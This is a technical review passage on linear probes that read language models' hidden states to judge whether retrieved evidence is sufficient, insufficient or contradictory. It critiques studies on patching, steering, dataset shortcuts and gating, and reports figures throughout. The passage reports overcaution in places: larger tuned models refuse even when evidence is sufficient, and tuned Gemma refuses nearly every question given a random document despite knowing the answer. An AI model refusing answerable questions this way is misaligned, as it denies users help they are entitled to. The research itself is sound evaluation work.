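A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state **h** as its input. To estimate the probability *p* that the evidence is sufficient, it computes

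p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = **w** · **h** + b.

Researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant b to labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1. Then z would be 1.5 and p about 0.82. With three classes, the probe computes one such sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

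If a probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label, but that information may not be about whether the passages are sufficient. If every sufficient set of passages were longer than every insufficient one, for example, a probe could succeed by detecting length. The model's later layers may also not use the information the probe detects. Similarly, the attention weights in Fusion-in-Decoder provided only correlational evidence until Akimoto and colleagues changed them.

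*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) reported strong evidence that models represent a question as unanswerable even while they answer it. Later work extended the paper's method to sets of retrieved documents.

### Sufficient, insufficient and contradictory evidence

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, fitted probes to 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. They took 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions and replaced the names in the documents, so that models could not answer from memory. Each question appears with three different sets of five documents:

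- a sufficient set, with the gold document and four distracting ones found by BM25
- an insufficient set, with five distracting documents
- a contradictory set, with the gold document, a copy edited to give a different answer, and three distracting documents

For the Falcon question, the contradictory set would contain the same article twice, once with Lando Calrissian's name and once with Jabba the Hutt's.

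For each model, the researchers chose the layer whose probe did best on validation questions, usually one near the middle. On test questions, these probes identified the right class 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The models' own replies were much less accurate. Even when the prompt told them to refuse or to report a conflict, most scored close to 33%. Small models and those without instruction tuning tended to answer regardless, while larger tuned ones often refused even when the evidence was sufficient. The table shows the percentage of cases classified correctly for the three models that followed the prompts best. The "replies" columns are averages over four prompts.

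| Model | Sufficient, replies | Sufficient, probe | Insufficient, replies | Insufficient, probe | Contradictory, replies | Contradictory, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73 | 85 | 66 | 87 | 76 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 69 | 94 | 93 | 58 | 84 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 41 | 86 | 97 | 93 | 44 | 90 |

OLMo almost always refused when it should have, but it handled fewer than half of the other cases correctly. With its best prompt, gpt-oss-20b scored 82% overall, the same as its probe, although the paper reports that the probe did better than prompting on every model. gpt-oss-20b was the only reasoning model in the test and could write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 64, so it may have worked out in writing what the other models failed to express.

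The comparison favours the probes because they learned from about 5,000 labelled examples built in the same way as the test, while the prompted models had none. The scoring also relied on particular refusal or conflict phrases, so a model that reported a contradiction in other words could be marked wrong. The largest gaps between probe and prompt scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions. For example, Qwen3.5-27B, which has had no instruction tuning, scored 91% with a probe and at most 50% with a prompt.

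Huq and colleagues also compared four versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. Probe accuracy was 75% for the base model and 78% for the final instruction-tuned one. Probes transferred well among the tuned versions but not between them and the base model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning introduces a representation the base model lacks. But the base model's own probe did almost as well, so tuning seems to have changed how the model stores the signal more than the amount of signal.

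### Transfer to new data

Four of the probes also worked on RAGTruth, a collection of ordinary retrieval examples, with an accuracy of 84% to 92%. These figures overstate how well the probes did. RAGTruth has no label for contradictory evidence, so the test had only two classes, and the macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, was only 0.63 to 0.65. If 90% of the examples belonged to one class, always choosing it would give 90% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.47. The probes probably did better than that, but they must have classified the rarer class poorly.

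Probes were also less accurate on longer inputs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the accuracy of a probe fitted to sets of five documents fell from 84% to 68% on sets of 20. Fitting the probe to sets of 20 raised accuracy only to 72%. It also dropped when the prompt put the question before the documents instead of after them.

### Replacing activations

Patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's later computation. Researchers run the model on one example, such as one with insufficient evidence, and save a hidden state. They then run it on an example with sufficient evidence, insert the saved state at the same layer and let the remaining layers continue.

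Huq and colleagues patched activations between 100 pairs of examples, at the layer where the probe worked best. They mainly measured what the probes predicted afterwards. When they patched activations from insufficient or contradictory examples into sufficient ones, the predictions changed to the inserted class more than 70% of the time in instruction-tuned models. Patching in the opposite direction produced smaller changes.

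This is weak evidence that the signal controls the answer. At the patched layer, the probe's input includes the numbers the researchers just inserted, so its prediction will almost certainly change. At later layers, the test shows that the signal persists, but not that it affects the model's answer.

In a further test, the researchers let the patched models write replies. Between 63% and 83% of these differed substantially in wording from the unpatched ones. But a change from one answer to another, such as from "Lando Calrissian" to "Jabba the Hutt", would also count as a complete change of wording, and the researchers do not report how often patching turned an answer into a refusal. A patch also carries over everything else in the hidden state, possibly including the subject of the other question. The researchers acknowledge that the signal does not fully explain what the models write.

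Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested whether changing a model's activations changes how often it abstains. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones and added the resulting "direction" to the activations of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it instead lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

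The direction clearly influences whether the models refuse to answer. But it makes them refuse even when the evidence is good, so it may represent the decision to refuse rather than the judgement behind it. The researchers also chose it from many candidates for its effect on refusals. It did contain information about the evidence, since it could classify questions as answerable or unanswerable without any intervention on the model. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions it identified fell by only 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained probe.

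### Relevant and distracting documents in larger models

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) measured how far adding a document moves a model's final hidden state. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets, and separated the questions each model could already answer from those it could not.

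Random documents moved the model's hidden state most, and relevant ones moved it relatively little. The researchers had expected relevant documents to move it most, at least on questions the model could not answer. The model was more likely to refuse when a document moved its hidden state far.

The next table shows what happened on the TriviaQA questions that Gemma could answer without a document. The figures are percentages of replies.

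| Document supplied | Base model, correct | Base model, refused | Tuned model, correct | Tuned model, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

Instruction tuning made Gemma refuse almost every time it got a random document, even though it could have answered from memory. Llama 4 refused less often, 58.8% of the time. This is a failure by Shen and colleagues' standard, under which a model should fall back on its own knowledge, but it is the right behaviour for a tool that should answer only from its documents.

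The movement was small on questions the models could not already answer, which Yeh and Li interpret as a sign that relevant documents often fail to influence the models. But with a relevant document, the tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the TriviaQA questions it had previously got wrong, which suggests that a small movement can be enough to change an answer.

Yeh and Li also conclude that the models have limited ability to distinguish relevant documents from distracting ones. In Llama 4, hidden states for random documents formed a separate group by layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated fully. But this conclusion comes from two-dimensional plots, which show only the two combinations of hidden-state values that vary most between examples and may miss a difference that a probe could easily detect. Yeh and Li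 fitted probes for five other comparisons, but not for relevant against distracting documents. In *Knowing Before Answering*, probes on middle layers did separate sets with a gold document from sets of distracting ones, so the activations probably contain more information than the plots show.

### Clues that give the label away

A high probe score is meaningful only if the examples are well constructed. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) show in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a test can reveal which evidence is sufficient through clues that have little to do with sufficiency. They compare a sufficient and an insufficient set of evidence from the same example and measure the fraction of comparisons in which a score ranks the sufficient set higher, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

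One common way to make evidence insufficient is to replace a needed passage with a distracting one. When the researchers did this with HotpotQA, the new passage typically covered 4.6% of the question's words, with rare words counting more, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A score based only on the worst-matching passage in each set reached 0.941. In IIRC, a dataset of questions with incomplete information, a score based only on the number of passages reached 0.891.

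Another method keeps the passage and changes the question. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, counting shared words scored 0.993 when the new question was unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when annotators had written the unanswerable question for that passage.

Adding other passages hides some of these clues. With 20 extra passages on both sides, the word-matching score on HotpotQA fell from 0.941 to 0.510. But a classifier that saw the passages without the question, and so could not judge whether they answered it, still reached 0.743.

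*Knowing Before Answering* is open to the same objection. Its sufficient sets contain a document about the question's subject, while its insufficient sets contain only documents that belong to other questions, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting a close match rather than an answer. The contradictory sets contain two nearly identical documents, and a probe could detect that repetition without detecting the disagreement.

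Huq and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts with two classifiers that read only the text: a word-frequency classifier, which scored 36%, and an untrained entailment model, which scored 37%. But the word-frequency classifier received the question and all the documents as one text, so it could not measure how well a single document matched the question or whether two documents matched each other. The researchers also reworded 60 examples by translating them into another language and back. Two of the probes still scored 83% and 80%, but rewording leaves both shortcuts largely intact. A better control would be a set with two copies of the gold document, which agree with each other. If the probe classified the set as contradictory, it would be detecting repetition.

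### RINSE

Chen and colleagues built a detector, RINSE, that judges sufficiency before a generator runs. It adds up three scores, after correcting each for the number of passages and putting them on a common scale:

- The coverage score measures how well the passages match each part of the question.
- The span score comes from a small model trained to find answers, and measures how strongly it prefers some piece of text to the option "no answer".
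- The latent score comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reads the question and up to five passages together. RINSE measures how far its hidden state at layer 17 points in a direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in other datasets.

The latent score is therefore a linear reading of activations, much like a probe. The paper's objection is to careless tests, not to probes.

RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model asked whether the evidence was sufficient. GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no, and a pair counted as half right if both answers were the same. This happened in 26% to 57% of pairs, so graded answers might have raised its score to match RINSE's.

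RINSE also benefits from some of the clues its developers warn about, because its coverage score rewards word matching. On HotpotQA pairs where the word-matching clue was equal on both sides, its score fell from 0.853 to 0.776. On IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, it fell from 0.926 to 0.773. RINSE keeps most of its ability under these controls, but each control removes only one clue.

### What survives the objection

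A probe that relies on a quirk of one dataset should fail on another with different quirks. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on MuSiQue, and vice versa. The two datasets make evidence insufficient in different ways. SQuAD 2.0 changes the question, while their version of MuSiQue keeps the question and replaces a needed paragraph with a similar but unhelpful one.

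The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable example above a random answerable one, ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 across six models. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.48 on MuSiQue, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues found that word matching also did poorly on both datasets, scoring 0.577 and 0.524, although they used a differently constructed version of MuSiQue.

These results make it likely that activations contain information about whether evidence is missing. But the signal that transfers across datasets is weaker than the one probes find within a single dataset. RINSE's latent score averaged only 0.744 on unfamiliar datasets. The signal also doesn't transfer reliably between different kinds of unanswerable question. When Kamiński and colleagues transferred probes between SQuAD 2.0 and maths problems with missing information, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94,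 depending on the model and the direction of transfer.

The evidence for a separate signal of contradiction is much weaker, because it comes from edited copies and nobody has shown that the signal transfers. None of these probes detects a false passage on its own. Many of the gold documents in *Knowing Before Answering* are deliberately false, because the researchers replaced the real names, yet the probes learned to classify them as sufficient. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes meant to detect false statements directly. They still performed well when the writing style changed, but their AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other medical datasets.

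### When a model encodes a judgement but does not act on it

Several studies report a wide gap between what a probe can detect in a model's activations and what the model writes. Some of these gaps come from comparing different measures. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, and the model's replies caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 points, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the share of hazards caught depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous.

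*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 models on claims with four grades of evidence. Probes identified the grade with a median accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 22.2% for the models' stated grades. However, 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the probes' median accuracy, unless that accuracy gives each grade equal weight.

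Sometimes a model's output scores already contain most of the information that a probe can find in its activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It always answered "yes", so it was right half the time. A probe of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but its lead tended to be smaller when the conclusion was invalid.

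A model could also distinguish sufficient from insufficient retrieved evidence and still answer every time. Suppose its log-odds of refusing rather than answering are −1 when the evidence is insufficient and −4 when it is sufficient. Both are negative, so it always answers if it picks the more likely option. Adding 2.5 to both would make it refuse only when the evidence is insufficient. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in RINSE is a partial example. It scored 0.540 when it had to write whether the evidence was sufficient, 0.664 when the researchers used its probabilities for "yes" and "no", and 0.744 when they read its hidden state, though the prompts and passages also differed.

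A probe can act as a gate that decides whether the model should answer, but choosing its threshold is difficult. Kamiński and colleagues tested such a gate on single questions, using probes and thresholds from other datasets. The gate raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct responses from 37.8% to 58.9%, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it to 63.6%. In two of the models, the gate blocked 94% to 99% of the maths questions and none of those from SQuAD 2.0. It still ranked questions better than chance within most datasets. RINSE had a similar problem as a gate in front of 12 generators. It reduced the share of cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

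Training the generator could connect the signal to its replies without a separate gate. If a model already encodes whether evidence is missing, mixed or abstention training may mainly teach it to use that information. This would help explain how training on about 1,000 questions made Llama 2 far more robust to random passages in Yoran and colleagues' experiment. But learning the task and its answer format could also explain much of that improvement. Fitting probes to the same model before and after mixed training would help separate these explanations. If the answers improved but probe accuracy stayed the same, the training would have taught the model to use information it already encoded.
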